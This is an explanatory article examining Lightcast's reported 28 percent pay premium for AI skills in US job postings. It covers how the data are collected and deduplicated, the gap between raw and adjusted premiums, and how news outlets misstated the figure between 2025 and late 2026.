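# Lightcast's Estimates of the Pay Premium for AI Skills

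## Lightcast's job-postings data and what it showed about AI pay before 2025

Lightcast is a labour-market data company that collects job advertisements from the internet and sells access to a database of them. In July 2025 it reported that US advertisements mentioning at least one skill in artificial intelligence (AI) offered 28 percent more pay than advertisements mentioning none. According to Quartz's *AI skills now add $18,000 to your salary, new study says*, that comes to almost $18,000 a year. By then economists had been using Lightcast's data to estimate the pay attached to AI skills for at least five years. They mostly estimated how much more an employer offers for AI skills when the jobs are otherwise alike, which is a good deal less than the simple difference in average pay.

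Lightcast was formerly called Burning Glass Technologies, the name used in older studies. Burning Glass started in 1999 with software for matching people to jobs. Around 2018, its customers included more than a dozen state and national governments, along with educational institutions, recruitment agencies and large employers. Lightcast now advertises 3 billion job postings, 1.2 billion career profiles and 242 million salary observations from 165 countries. Researchers use the postings heavily because official surveys seldom record which skills an employer wants. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta used them in *By Degree(s)* (2025) to track employers' demand for AI skills from 2010 to 2024.

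### From advertisement to data

Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes how programs called spiders copy advertisements from job boards and company websites. Lightcast counts more than 220,000 of these sites, including past sources. The spiders most often visit the sites with the newest jobs or the most frequent changes. Advertisements on sites visited daily reach the published data within 36 hours.

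Lightcast discards up to 80 percent of incoming postings as duplicates. Its web crawler first skips any posting it has already collected from the same site. Software then compares job title, company and location across sites, and treats any match within 60 days as a copy of the first advertisement. In Lightcast's example, an employer runs the same advertisement every day for a year on different sites, and the database counts six postings. Lightcast also removes about 1 percent of the data each month as noise, which covers pyramid schemes and sexually explicit material but also gig work, military recruitment and trucking.

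In Lightcast's data, a job posting is an online job advertisement, with duplicates removed. It is not the same as a vacancy. Lightcast describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing" and concedes on a help page that one posting rarely equals one job opportunity.

A language-processing model then searches the text for words and phrases from Lightcast's catalogue of skills, using context to determine, for instance, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. It finds an average of 13 skills per posting. Lightcast assigns each posting an occupation using hand-written rules, or a machine-learning model when no rule fits.

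An AI posting is one that mentions at least one skill on a list of AI skills. A posting for an engineer who will build machine-learning models qualifies, and so does one for a marketing manager who should be comfortable with an AI writing tool, if the tool is on the list. Lightcast adds skills to the list over time and runs its latest software over the entire archive every month, so when it added "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could tag old postings with that skill too. The number of AI postings in a given past year therefore depends a little on when a researcher obtained the data.

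When a job posting states a salary or salary range, Lightcast records it and converts between hourly and annual rates. It does not estimate pay for postings that leave it out. These figures are advertised pay, and the person hired may earn more or less. *New Skills, Higher Pay* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026), a study by three economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses the midpoint of each range, so a posting offering $90,000 to $150,000 counts as $120,000.

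Outsiders cannot easily tell how often these errors occur. Work Shift, a news site on education and work, points out that companies selling such data do not publish their error rates.

### How well the postings match official figures

Job-postings data are usually compared with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers each month about their unfilled jobs. JOLTS counts an opening in every month that it stays open, while Burning Glass counted a posting only in the month it first appeared. To make the two comparable, the company scaled up its count using the ratio of new to active advertisements in another database. The adjusted count equaled 85 percent of JOLTS openings for 2016.

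Later figures are higher. Koll and colleagues cite a Lightcast estimate of 92.6 percent on average since 2013, and a Lightcast help page puts the average since 2013 at 99.1 percent. The monthly reprocessing of old data may explain some of the difference. Each figure is one total divided by another, so a result of 99 percent means the two totals are nearly equal, which could happen even if Lightcast missed many openings and counted others twice. The comparison also leaves out hiring without an advertised vacancy. Work Shift cites research by the economist Steven Davis and colleagues, who found that establishments reporting no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40 percent of all hires in the next.

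The mix of jobs in the postings matters more for estimating pay than the total number. Burning Glass compared its postings from June 2017 to June 2018 with official employment figures and found a correlation of 0.98 across states but only about 0.62 across occupations. Management, computing and healthcare professions were overrepresented. Food preparation, construction and office support were underrepresented because employers in those fields often recruit by word of mouth or with a sign in the window. The newer Lightcast figures that Koll and colleagues cite show the same pattern, with correlations of 0.98 across states and 0.74 across occupations.

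The OECD's *How well do online job postings match national sources* checks Lightcast's data for Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and finds that the postings match national statistics considerably better by region than by occupation or sector. Online postings lean towards professional work and over-represent some fields, including computing, so an average over all postings describes the online job market rather than the whole job market.

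### The dispute over advertised pay

Most US postings in the older data state no pay. Batra, Michaud and Mongey made this their main point in a 2023 working paper, *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*. In Koll and colleagues' summary of the objection, pay was often missing from postings or given as a range too broad to be of much use.

The main defence of the data comes from *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (Hazell and Taska, 2023), a study of whether employers cut starting pay in recessions, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Its figures support part of the complaint. Only about a fifth of the US postings that Burning Glass collected between January 2010 and June 2020 stated pay, and most of those gave a range. After dropping the ranges and making several further cuts, Hazell and Taska had a main sample equal to 0.8 percent of US vacancies.

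They then checked whether pay in this small sample resembled what new hires earn. They used the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, to identify people who had just changed jobs or come out of unemployment, and compared average pay by state and quarter in the two sources. Where posted pay was 1 percent higher, new hires' pay in the survey was about 1.06 percent higher, close to the one-for-one relation that accurate postings would produce. Results by industry and by occupation were similar.

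Hazell and Taska give reasons to expect this. In an earlier survey of job-seekers, between 30 and 65 percent accepted the pay the employer set without bargaining. Advertising costs money, which discourages employers from leaving outdated offers online, and the median posting stays up for only 23 days.

Posted pay tracks the survey figures less closely than the headline coefficient suggests. After Hazell and Taska controlled for permanent differences between states, posted pay explained only about 3 percent of the remaining variation in the survey figures. They attributed the weak fit to noise in the survey. Taska worked at Burning Glass, the company that supplied the job-postings data.

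Batra and colleagues were concerned with how much pay information the postings contain, while Hazell and Taska examined whether the available information is sound on average, so their positions are less opposed than they look. Neither point settles whether advertised pay can be used to estimate the premium for AI skills. Such an estimate depends on differences between postings within an occupation, and Hazell and Taska tested averages across whole states, industries and occupations. Pay ranges are a particular worry. Koll and colleagues found that postings asking for newly emerged skills of any kind, AI or not, offered about 2.4 percent more than closely comparable postings. When they kept only postings with a single pay figure, the difference fell to about 1.4 percent. They suggest that employers who state one figure may have tighter pay scales, but the drop still shows that the treatment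 of ranges can change a result.

Missing pay data has become less of a problem because several US states have passed laws requiring employers to disclose pay. Koll and colleagues restrict their pay analysis to 2020 through 2024 because of these laws. They had 77.7 million US postings with stated pay, more than the first studies of AI pay had.

### The first estimates for AI skills

Research on AI pay uses two measures, the raw gap and the adjusted premium. The raw gap is the difference in advertised pay between AI postings and all other postings, without accounting for differences between the jobs. The adjusted premium is the difference that remains after a statistical model accounts for specific features of the jobs, such as occupation, industry, place or employer.

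Hazell and Taska illustrate a related problem with an economy of bankers and baristas, and their example also works here with some invented salaries. Suppose a bank offers $120,000 to analysts with AI skills and $110,000 to analysts without them, while a café offers baristas $30,000. If there is one posting for each job, the two postings without AI skills average $70,000, and the raw gap is 71 percent. But the bank pays only 9 percent extra for AI skills, and the rest of the gap arises because the lower-paying café job doesn't ask for them.

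Economists usually deal with this through fixed effects, which restrict a comparison to postings in the same group, such as those from the same employer in the same year. A bank that pays everyone well then doesn't raise the estimate, because the model compares its AI postings only with its other postings. Each added set of fixed effects removes another way the jobs might differ, but no set removes them all, since two analyst jobs at one bank can still differ in seniority.

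*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, 2020), with Taska again a co-author, was an early study of AI pay using Burning Glass data. It covers postings from 2010 to 2019, before generative AI reached most workplaces. Demand for AI skills rose sharply over the decade and was highest in computing occupations, followed by architecture and engineering, the sciences and management. The study found a large pay premium for postings that required AI skills, with the largest premium in managerial jobs.

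They also found that firms with a high share of AI postings offered higher pay in their postings that asked for no AI skills. If employers who want AI skills generally pay more, then part of any pay gap between AI postings and the rest is due to the employer rather than the skill.

Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2024) give both the raw and the adjusted pay premium for the United Kingdom in *Skills or Degree*. They used about eleven million Lightcast postings from January 2018 to June 2024 and counted a posting as AI if it mentioned at least one of 157 AI and machine-learning skills. AI postings advertised around £50,000 on average, compared with slightly under £30,000 for postings in general, a raw gap they describe as around 75 percent.

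Bone and colleagues then controlled for the education and years of experience that a posting asked for, and for its year, region, industry and broad occupation. This reduced the premium to 23 percent, less than half the raw gap. (The 23 percent is a difference in logarithms, which economists often read as a percentage. The exact conversion is about 26 percent.) On the same scale, a master's degree was worth 13 percent and a doctorate 33 percent. Bone and colleagues argue from this that employers hiring for AI work had begun to pay for skills more than for degrees.

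Even 23 percent may overstate what employers pay for the skill itself. The model sorted all jobs into just nine occupational groups, and the British classification puts nurses, teachers and software developers together as professionals. The model also did not control for the employer, so the pattern that Azar and colleagues found in the United States could be inflating the British figure as well. Nor did it control for the number of skills listed, which was 15 or 16 in AI postings and about five in the average posting, so some of the premium may reflect higher pay for demanding jobs in general. Koll and colleagues, who controlled for both the employer and the number of skills, found premiums of about 9 percent at most for AI skills, though they used US data and a different list.

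The regression behind the British estimate also used only 899,160 of the eleven million postings, or roughly one in twelve. About 39 percent of all postings stated pay, compared with only 31 percent of AI postings.

The figure was still in use in February 2026, when the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) described it as the extra salary that candidates with AI skills command over "otherwise comparable candidates". But Bone and colleagues had compared job advertisements and had no data on who applied, who got the jobs or what the employers finally paid them.

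## July 2025: how "Beyond the Buzz" reached 28 percent

Lightcast's *Beyond The Buzz* (2025), a report for people who plan training at colleges and companies, puts the pay premium at 28 percent for job postings with at least one AI skill and "up to 43%" for those with at least two. The report describes no adjustment for the kind of job, so both figures appear to be raw pay gaps.

Lightcast doesn't publish the pay levels behind these percentages. If the $18,000 premium is 28 percent of the pay in postings without AI skills, that pay is about $64,000, and postings with AI skills advertise about $82,000. A 43 percent premium would put postings with two or more AI skills at about $92,000.

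The two groups of AI postings overlap, because a posting with three AI skills also has at least one. The pay gap for postings with exactly one AI skill must therefore be smaller than 28 percent. If the figures are averages and two in five AI postings mention two or more skills, postings with a single skill would advertise only 18 percent more pay than postings with none, and the bigger jump would be from one skill to two or more. Lightcast doesn't give the real split, yet it tells employers that the "biggest value jump happens with the first AI skill" and attributes the full 28 percent to that skill.

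A chart compares median advertised pay within 21 career areas, Lightcast's term for broad groups of occupations such as Sales or Finance. For each area, it marks the median for all postings, for those with at least one AI skill and for those with two or more. The scale runs from $40,000 to $140,000, but the marks have no figures beside them, so readers have to estimate the gaps. The chart omits four of Lightcast's 25 career areas: agriculture, the military, the performing arts and personal services.

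The chart also uses a different baseline from the headline figure, because it compares AI postings with all postings, including the AI postings themselves. This makes almost no difference in hospitality, where one posting in a thousand mentions AI, but it makes the gap look slightly smaller in information technology (IT) and computer science, where 14 percent do. If AI postings there paid 20 percent more on average than non-AI postings, they would pay about 17 percent more than the average for all IT and computer science postings.

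### AI jobs outside IT

Lightcast's other main finding is that most AI postings are now outside IT and computer science. Their share rose from 39 percent in 2019 to 51 percent in 2024. The 28 percent premium covers all AI postings, including the 49 percent in IT and computer science. Because the two findings appear side by side, a reader could easily mistake it for the premium employers offer for AI skills in non-technical work, for which Lightcast gives no overall figure.

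Many of the jobs outside IT are still technical. Engineering is a separate career area from IT, and so is Science and Research. Finance includes quantitative analysts, who build mathematical models of markets and risk, and about a quarter of the postings for them mention AI. The AI skills listed in postings outside IT are often technical too. Machine learning appears in 60 percent of AI postings in science and 48 percent in finance. In transportation, 40 percent of AI postings mention autonomous driving, and in maintenance and repair, 24 percent mention robotics.

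In 2024, Lightcast counted a little over 80,000 postings that asked for generative AI skills, a group that includes ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. About 29,000 of those postings were outside IT. *By Degree(s)*, using a slightly different list of skills, found nearly 628,000 postings that asked for any AI skill that year. Roughly one AI posting in eight therefore mentioned generative AI, so the 28 percent is a poor guide to what employers offer someone who can use a chatbot well.

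According to Lightcast, the largest pay gaps are in Customer and Client Support, Sales, and Manufacturing and Production. AI postings are rare in all three, making up 1.04 percent of postings in customer support, 0.76 percent in sales and 0.52 percent in manufacturing in 2024. (Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) later put them at 2.5 percent of all US postings, up 55 percent in a year.) A large gap in sales could mean that employers pay a salesperson much more for knowing AI. It could also mean that the one sales posting in 130 that mentions AI is for an unusual job, such as selling software to large companies, while many of the others are for shop work. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right.

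In two career areas, the pay premium is smaller for two or more AI skills than for one: Marketing and Public Relations, and Science and Research. Lightcast offers two explanations. The result may be noise, because few postings both state pay and mention several AI skills. Postings with several AI skills may also more often be for "more specialized or junior positions", while those with one are often for senior people who use AI to support their existing expertise.

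Both explanations affect how to read the rest of the chart. Marketing and science have the highest shares of AI postings after IT, at about 8 and 6 percent. If small samples are a problem there, they may also be a problem in manufacturing, where the share is about half a percent. However, the career areas differ in size, and Lightcast doesn't say how many postings each mark represents. In the second explanation, Lightcast acknowledges that seniority can make two skills look less valuable than one. Seniority can also raise the apparent premium for having one skill rather than none.

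### What the methodology covers and omits

In a two-page methodology near the end, Lightcast describes how it collects postings, removes duplicates and classifies the rest. It warns that coverage varies by industry and place and that employers may leave out skills they take for granted. It also explains its list of more than 300 AI skills, which fall into nine groups that it created to support its research for Stanford University's annual AI Index report. The methodology includes the full prompt Lightcast used to have ChatGPT rate how exposed various skills are to AI.

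In the methodology, Lightcast doesn't explain whether the 28 percent figure compares averages or medians, which years the figure covers, or how the company handled postings that give a salary range.

Lightcast also doesn't disclose how many postings stated pay. Lightcast's *AI Skills Command 28% Salary Premium as Demand Shifts Beyond Tech Industry* (2025), the press release for the report, describes an analysis of "over 1.3 billion job postings". That is Lightcast's entire US collection since 2012, but the pay comparison can have used only the postings that stated pay. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?* (2025), an article by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses Lightcast data and finds that about 53 percent of postings have stated pay since January 2024. If AI postings did so at the same rate, about 330,000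 of those from 2024 stated pay. That is plenty for a national figure, but some career areas may have few postings left once Lightcast splits them by the number of AI skills.

Whether a posting states pay also depends on where the job is. The New York Fed economists looked at Colorado, California, Washington and New York City, which were early to require pay in job advertisements and together account for about 20 percent of US postings. In the month each law took effect, the share of postings with pay rose by an average of 20 percentage points. About a quarter of the postings subject to these laws still omit pay. Before the laws, the largest firms were the least likely to state it. A comparison limited to postings that state pay could therefore give extra weight to expensive places such as California and New York City, possibly more for AI postings than for others. Lightcast's report has no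 information on whether this happened.

*Beyond the Buzz* omits the number of postings that listed pay. Lightcast's software displays this number so that users can judge how well those postings represent the rest, according to its help page *Advertised Salary (Job Posting Analytics)*.

The five career-area chapters, on marketing, human resources, finance, science and education, don't fill these gaps. Each gives the share of postings that mention AI in particular occupations, lists the most requested AI skills and recommends training. Their only measure of pay is a score called "skill value", which Lightcast defines as the salary premium associated with a skill, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In finance, consulting scores 100 and governance 74. In science, deep learning scores 100.

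These scores can't be converted back into dollars, and they may partly measure seniority. Lightcast says that leadership and decision-making have high value in science, but employers are more likely to ask for leadership when they hire someone senior. Lightcast doesn't describe any controls for occupation, seniority, employer or place, either for these scores or for the pay figures anywhere in the report.

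The company had the data for such controls. Lightcast records the employer, location, required education and years of experience for each posting where it can. Its *Compensation Model Documentation* also describes another way to estimate the pay attached to a skill, using welders as an example. The model starts with the range of official wages for welders, then uses postings for welders with the chosen skills to estimate where their pay falls in that range. It needs at least 100 such postings. For a particular region, it adjusts the result for local wages. The model doesn't control for employer or seniority, but it does compare workers within the same occupation. Lightcast doesn't mention using it for the 28 percent figure.

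### How the mix of jobs can create a pay gap

Without controls, a gap of this size could appear even if no employer paid extra for AI skills. Suppose all IT jobs pay $110,000 and all other jobs pay $60,000, whether or not they ask for AI skills, and that IT makes up 49 percent of the postings that ask for AI skills and 7 percent of those that don't. All of these numbers are invented except the 49 percent.

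| | AI postings | Other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Share in IT, at $110,000 | 49% | 7% |
| Share outside IT, at $60,000 | 51% | 93% |
| Average advertised pay | $84,500 | $63,500 |

In the example, AI postings pay 33 percent more on average, entirely because a larger share of them are IT jobs. The invented 7 percent is probably too high. *By Degree(s)* reports that 1.7 percent of all postings asked for AI skills in 2024. Combined with Lightcast's figures for IT, that implies a share of about 5 percent, which would widen the pay gap slightly. The example uses averages, but medians also depend on the mix of jobs when pay varies within each group.

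The example shows that job mix could produce a gap as large as Lightcast's, but doesn't establish that job mix caused it. In the example, all IT jobs pay one salary and all other jobs pay another, so AI postings wouldn't advertise higher pay than other postings in the same career area. Lightcast reports that they do, so the split between IT and other jobs doesn't explain the whole gap.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the mix of jobs inside each career area. In finance, about 26 percent of postings for quantitative analysts mention AI, compared with 0.4 percent for accounting clerks and 0.3 percent for payroll specialists. Comparing AI postings with all finance postings therefore partly means comparing analysts with clerks. In education, postings for university teachers and curriculum designers are far more likely to mention AI than postings for schoolteachers.

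Across the whole market, postings that require a degree are also more likely to ask for AI skills. *By Degree(s)* found AI skills in 0.5 percent of the 2024 postings that required a high school diploma, 4.7 percent of those that required a bachelor's degree, and 5.3 percent of those that required a doctorate or professional degree. Jobs that require a degree generally pay more with or without AI skills, so a raw pay gap attributes part of the premium for a degree to AI skills.

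None of this rules out a real premium for AI skills within similar jobs. Lightcast's published figures just don't allow anyone to calculate it.

### From advertised pay to the return on training

Lightcast states the finding accurately in several places. In the pay section of *Beyond The Buzz*, it writes that postings with AI skills "advertise salaries 28% higher". The report's download page and the press release also compare postings that list AI skills with postings that don't.

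Lightcast makes a stronger claim in its preview of the findings, where it writes that jobs with AI skills carry a premium over "comparable roles" without them. That would describe an adjusted premium, which Lightcast does not report. Koll and colleagues, who did compare similar jobs, found much smaller premiums. Lightcast had made a similar claim in May 2025, on a web page about AI skills around the world. It wrote that jobs requesting AI skills pay notably more than "identical roles" without them, with the highest premiums for occupations such as architects and lawyers. Comparing lawyers with lawyers is better than comparing whole career areas, but two jobs for lawyers can still differ a great deal in seniority, employer and city.

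By the end of the report's first part, the claim is about workers rather than job postings: "Workers with AI skills earn 28% more than those without them." The advertisement for Lightcast's *Beyond the Buzz* webinar, scheduled for September 3, used almost the same line. But the figures cover only job postings, and Lightcast itself points out that many people use AI at work in jobs whose postings never mentioned it. Bray (2021) had also warned in *Use Advertised Salary Data to Explore Wage Trends*, a post on the company's website, that the advertised salary is not necessarily what the employee receives.

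Lightcast makes the same inference about generative AI. It writes that because more than 80,000 postings in 2024 listed generative AI skills, "we know that more than 80 ..." That may well be true, given how many people use such tools, but it doesn't follow from the postings, some of which may never have led to a hire.

Lightcast's boldest claims are about training. It tells employers that the 28 percent represents "immediate, quantifiable ROI" (return on investment), and tells colleges that their programs can now "promise concrete financial outcomes" to prospective students. To calculate a return on training, Lightcast would need to know what the training costs and how much more the same people earn afterwards, but it reports neither. A customer service agent who takes an AI course still has the same job the next day, and the pay gap between two sets of job advertisements doesn't show whether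 the employer will raise the agent's pay. The agent might move to a better-paid job that asks for AI skills, but that job may also require a degree or several years of experience.

The readers whom Lightcast urges to invest in training are also its potential customers. The report contains full-page advertisements for three Lightcast products and services: Talent Transform, software that helps employers track the skills each role needs; Skillabi, which compares a college's courses with what employers ask for; and Professional Services, which offers custom versions of the report's analysis. Two case studies describe how Cisco Networking Academy and Guild, both training providers, use Lightcast's data. An August 2025 blog post, *The Generative AI Job Market* (Hatton, Magrini and Milde, 2025), repeats the finding that 51 percent of AI postings are outside IT and ends by inviting readers to contact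 Lightcast about their "AI talent strategy".

AI postings may well advertise salaries 28 percent higher, but Lightcast has a commercial interest in readers taking that gap as the value of a skill they can teach or buy. Its advertisement for Talent Transform describes AI as "commanding a 28% salary premium" and doesn't mention job postings.

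## How the figure was reported and reused, July 2025 to late 2026

Lightcast announced its finding in a press release on July 23, 2025, writing that job postings including AI skills "offer 28% higher salaries" than postings without them, or nearly $18,000 more a year. This description was accurate, but Lightcast left out the 43 percent figure and the report's warnings about job-postings data. It also gave the number of postings, over 1.3 billion, without explaining that this was its whole US collection since 2012, and at least two later writers misstated what the number covered.

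The release quotes only Cole Napper, Lightcast's vice president of research. He warned that companies treating AI as a niche skill would have to compete for talent with companies that had trained everyone, and that educators who waited would lose students and funding. Neither warning is about pay, and the release has no recruitment or enrollment data to support them.

### Fortune and HR Brew

Four days later, Fortune wrongly applied the 28 percent premium to non-tech jobs alone. In *AI is driving mass layoffs in tech, but it's boosting salaries*, Paoli and Lichtenberg (2025) wrote that postings for non-tech roles with AI skills were "soaring in value" and that "these postings" offered 28 percent more. The headline placed the $18,000 "everywhere else", meaning outside tech. But Lightcast's figure covers all AI postings, about half of which were in IT and computer science. Lightcast also published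 a single pay gap and no trend, so its report can't show that the value of AI skills is soaring. The press release had made it easy to link the premium to non-tech jobs, since its headline put the premium and the shift "beyond tech industry" in one sentence.

Paoli and Lichtenberg also took the fall in IT's share of AI postings, from 61 to 49 percent, as a sign that traditional tech roles were contracting. That share would fall even in a growing tech sector if demand for AI skills grew faster elsewhere. According to Lightcast, the proportion of IT and computer science postings that mention AI rose from 9 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2024.

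Paoli and Lichtenberg wrote that in marketing and science "even single AI skills can yield large returns". Lightcast had warned that small samples in those two career areas might explain why one skill appeared to pay better than two.

They did report a limit that Lightcast's press release had left out. Napper told them that the research didn't show the income levels of the higher-paying postings. He thought pay might be compressing somewhat, with well-paid tech jobs disappearing while lower-paid jobs paid slightly better, and said Lightcast planned follow-up research. The loss of well-paid tech jobs from the AI postings would shrink the raw gap even if no employer changed the pay it offered.

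Napper also spoke of a "cost to complacency", which Fortune took to include a significant salary cut. Lightcast's comparison of job postings doesn't show anyone taking a pay cut. The only outside source in the article, Christina Inge, who runs an AI marketing service, said that workers fluent in AI were "well worth the extra pay". Fortune disclosed that it used generative AI for the first draft and that an editor checked the facts.

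HR Brew, a publication for human resources staff, treated the same figure as a cost. Cohen (2025), in *AI talent comes at a 30% salary premium*, wrote that adding AI skills to job descriptions "could cost employers 28% more". Fortune republished the article on August 11. Taken literally, the claim means that an employer would have to pay 28 percent more for the same job after adding AI skills to the advertisement, but Lightcast had compared different jobs, not one job before and after such a change. A company that wants its next payroll clerk to know ChatGPT may have to offer more, but it can't work out how much more from Lightcast's figure.

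Cohen dated all 1.3 billion postings to 2024. The Atlanta Fed reported 628,000 AI postings for that year, or 1.7 percent of the total, which implies only about 37 million US postings. Cohen also wrote that 51 percent of the AI roles were outside "tech-related industries", but Lightcast had sorted postings by occupation, so it would count a programmer at a bank as IT and an accountant at a software company as finance.

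Napper told Cohen that the premium existed because more employers wanted AI skills while the number of workers who had them stayed about the same, though the article includes no figures for the supply of workers. He expected workers to catch up eventually through training, but advised employers to recruit early because waiting would "cost you even more". Both predictions could come true if demand keeps growing faster than supply for a few years, but the premium should shrink once workers catch up. A student choosing a course in 2025 might therefore graduate after the shortage had ended.

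### Headlines about your salary

The least accurate claims appeared in headlines addressed to individual workers. Quartz reported in its text that postings listing AI skills pay 28 percent more than those that don't, which is close to what Lightcast measured. But in its headline it wrote that AI skills "add $18,000 to your salary", and it opened by advising anyone looking for a raise to learn AI. Job postings don't record increases in an individual's pay.

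In September, Entrepreneur went further in *You Can Get Paid $18,000 More a Year By Adding AI Skills* (Shibu, 2025). The body of the article also compared postings correctly, but in the headline Entrepreneur promised the extra pay for adding AI skills "to Your Resume". An applicant who lists AI skills may still not get one of the better-paid jobs.

Shibu's article itself may have misled readers more by wrongly stating that the AI skills employers most often requested were ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Lightcast's report lists the ten most requested skills of any kind in AI postings, and the only AI skills among them are "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Only about one in eight AI postings mentioned generative AI. Anyone who relied on Entrepreneur could conclude that employers were paying an extra $18,000 for knowing how to use a chatbot.

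In the headline of *Got AI skills?* (Wright, 2025), ZDNET used the larger figure and told readers they could earn "43% more in your next job". Lightcast had given 43 percent as an upper figure, and only for postings with at least two AI skills. In the article itself, Wright accurately wrote that jobs requiring AI-related skills offer higher salaries than jobs that don't.

Gizmodo's headline, *Here's How Much More AI-Skilled Workers Make*, is about what workers earn, but the article more carefully reports that jobs requiring AI skills "advertised" a 28 percent premium. Unusually, it also compared Lightcast's figure with other estimates, including one from the accounting firm PwC and one from Foote Partners, which found that employers paid 19 to 23 percent more for practical AI skills and 9 to 11 percent more for AI certifications.

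Gizmodo also cited the British premium of 23 percent, which is Bone and colleagues' adjusted figure. Their raw gap of around 75 percent is the one comparable to Lightcast's 28 percent. Gizmodo didn't mention the difference, so readers could easily have thought the 23 and 28 percent estimates confirmed each other.

Elena Magrini, Lightcast's head of global research, was more cautious than the headline writers. She told CNBC there were "signals that employers are willing to pay premium salaries" for AI skills, a comment that both Shibu and Gizmodo quoted.

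Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, opened its article *AI Skills Needed in Many Postgrad Careers* (Mowreader, 2025) with demand rather than pay. It reported that postings for generative AI skills outside IT rose ninefold between 2022 and 2024, which matches Lightcast's counts of 3,220 and 29,045. Job postings are much better evidence for a rise like this than for a pay premium, because measuring the rise only requires counting postings.

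None of the articles in Fortune, HR Brew, Quartz, Entrepreneur and Gizmodo quoted an independent economist on the 28 percent figure. Shibu did quote one, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, from an Axios interview, but his comments were about a study that found falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs affected by AI.

### Lightcast's newer data

In 2026, Lightcast again supplied job-postings data for Stanford's AI Index. Its two web pages about that work cover how many postings ask for AI skills, which skills they name and where the jobs are, but not what they pay. They do show how much the pool of AI postings behind the 28 percent premium had changed. According to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), California had 170,881 AI postings in 2025, or 17.18 percent of the national total. That implies nearly a million AI postings nationwide, compared with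 the Atlanta Fed's 628,000 for 2024.

Lightcast also added 24 skills to its list and created a tenth group for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Lightcast, postings that mention agentic AI skills rose from 0.06 percent of all US postings in 2024 to 0.23 percent in 2025, while mentions of ChatGPT and chatbots fell. A pay gap calculated from the 2025 postings could therefore differ from 28 percent even if employers offered the same pay for each kind of job.

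Lightcast has published at least one newer pay figure for AI jobs, though it doesn't update the 28 percent premium. Lightcast's *Emerging skills in AI jobs* tracks changes in demand from January 2022 to April 2026, using a list of more than 400 AI skills. Among AI postings that asked for "trustworthiness", median advertised pay was $84,400 in 2022 and $181,100 in 2025.

The increase probably came from the word appearing in advertisements for different jobs, rather than from employers valuing trustworthiness that much more after three years. Employers may have once used it to describe the person they wanted to hire, and now use it for the "trustworthy AI" that their engineers build. Pay in a group of postings can more than double when the jobs in the group change. The figure also isn't compared with pay in postings that don't mention AI, so it can't be turned into a premium.

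### Back in circulation in autumn 2026

The staffing firm Randstad had already hosted Napper in January 2026 at a webinar, *2026 strategic kickoff* (2026). On September 29 it held another, on salary trends for 2027, and presented Lightcast data that included the same 28 percent. Three weeks later, the trade publication Human Resources Director covered the second webinar in *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026). The article correctly describes the figure as advertised pay, traces it to the July 2025 report, and repeats Lightcast's caution about small samples. But it compares AI jobs with "similar roles". Lightcast never published that comparison, although it used the phrase "comparable roles" in the report's preview.

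The article again uses the phrase "similar roles" for the 43 percent figure, and the published text still contains an editor's query about it: "confirm whether this figure is updated for 2026 or carried over". The rest of the article suggests that it was carried over, because the three career areas with the largest premiums are the same as in 2025, as are the odd results in marketing and science.

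*Human Resources Director* estimated from Lightcast's chart that healthcare postings with two or more AI skills advertise salaries about $28,000 higher. Only one healthcare posting in 270 mentioned any AI skill in 2024, and the career area includes both doctors and care assistants, so the mix of jobs may explain much of that gap.

In an interview for the article, Elizabeth Crofoot, Lightcast's principal economist, said that many employers add "artificial intelligence" to postings to attract applicants. The first AI skill in a posting is often just that phrase, or a tool such as ChatGPT or Claude. The second tends to be more specialized, and at that point pay starts to "really differentiate job postings".

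This is almost the reverse of Lightcast's message to employers in July 2025, which was that the first skill brought the biggest jump in value. Crofoot's version makes more sense. If employers add a fashionable AI phrase to postings for ordinary jobs, those jobs still pay ordinary wages and lower the average for AI postings. The 28 percent figure could then understate the pay gap for jobs that really involve AI. But those jobs may also be more senior or more technical, so a larger gap wouldn't necessarily mean a larger reward for the skill.

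In Randstad's own survey, more than 63 percent of employees said their pay still depended strictly on job titles and pay bands (fixed salary ranges for each role). Human Resources Director took this as evidence that many employers hadn't paid the AI premium. The survey doesn't quite show that, because an employer with rigid bands can still pay AI specialists well by giving them a higher title. But it suggests that if pay depends on title, AI postings may advertise higher pay because they are for better-paid titles, and an employee who learns AI but keeps the same title gets nothing extra.

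Crofoot said that the organizations she talks to are hesitant to include skills of any kind in their pay frameworks. According to Randstad, many employers instead use bonuses, which they can cut later. In the US digital sector, base pay is growing by 2.5 to 3.8 percent, while bonuses go disproportionately to specialists in areas such as AI automation. Some of that bonus money might not appear in advertised salaries.

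Crofoot recommended that employers that can't afford to hire people with AI skills train their existing staff. The advice is sensible, but it undercuts the promise Lightcast made to colleges and workers in 2025, because an employer that trains its staff to avoid paying the market premium presumably doesn't intend to give them a 28 percent raise afterwards. Some of them could leave for a better offer, and Lightcast did warn employers in 2025 that skilled staff might be underpaid and hard to keep.

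The 28 percent figure was still in use by December, when NextChapter, a company that helps people change jobs, cited it on its web page *AI Skills Salary Premium*. The page wrongly describes Lightcast's 1.3 billion postings as worldwide. NextChapter's own data come from current US postings on employers' websites. Median advertised pay is $195,000 in postings that ask for a specific AI skill and $133,000 in postings that never mention AI, a raw gap of 46.7 percent. When NextChapter compares only postings with the same function, level and industry, the gap falls to 19.8 percent overall and from 52.5 to 12.5 percent in security jobs.

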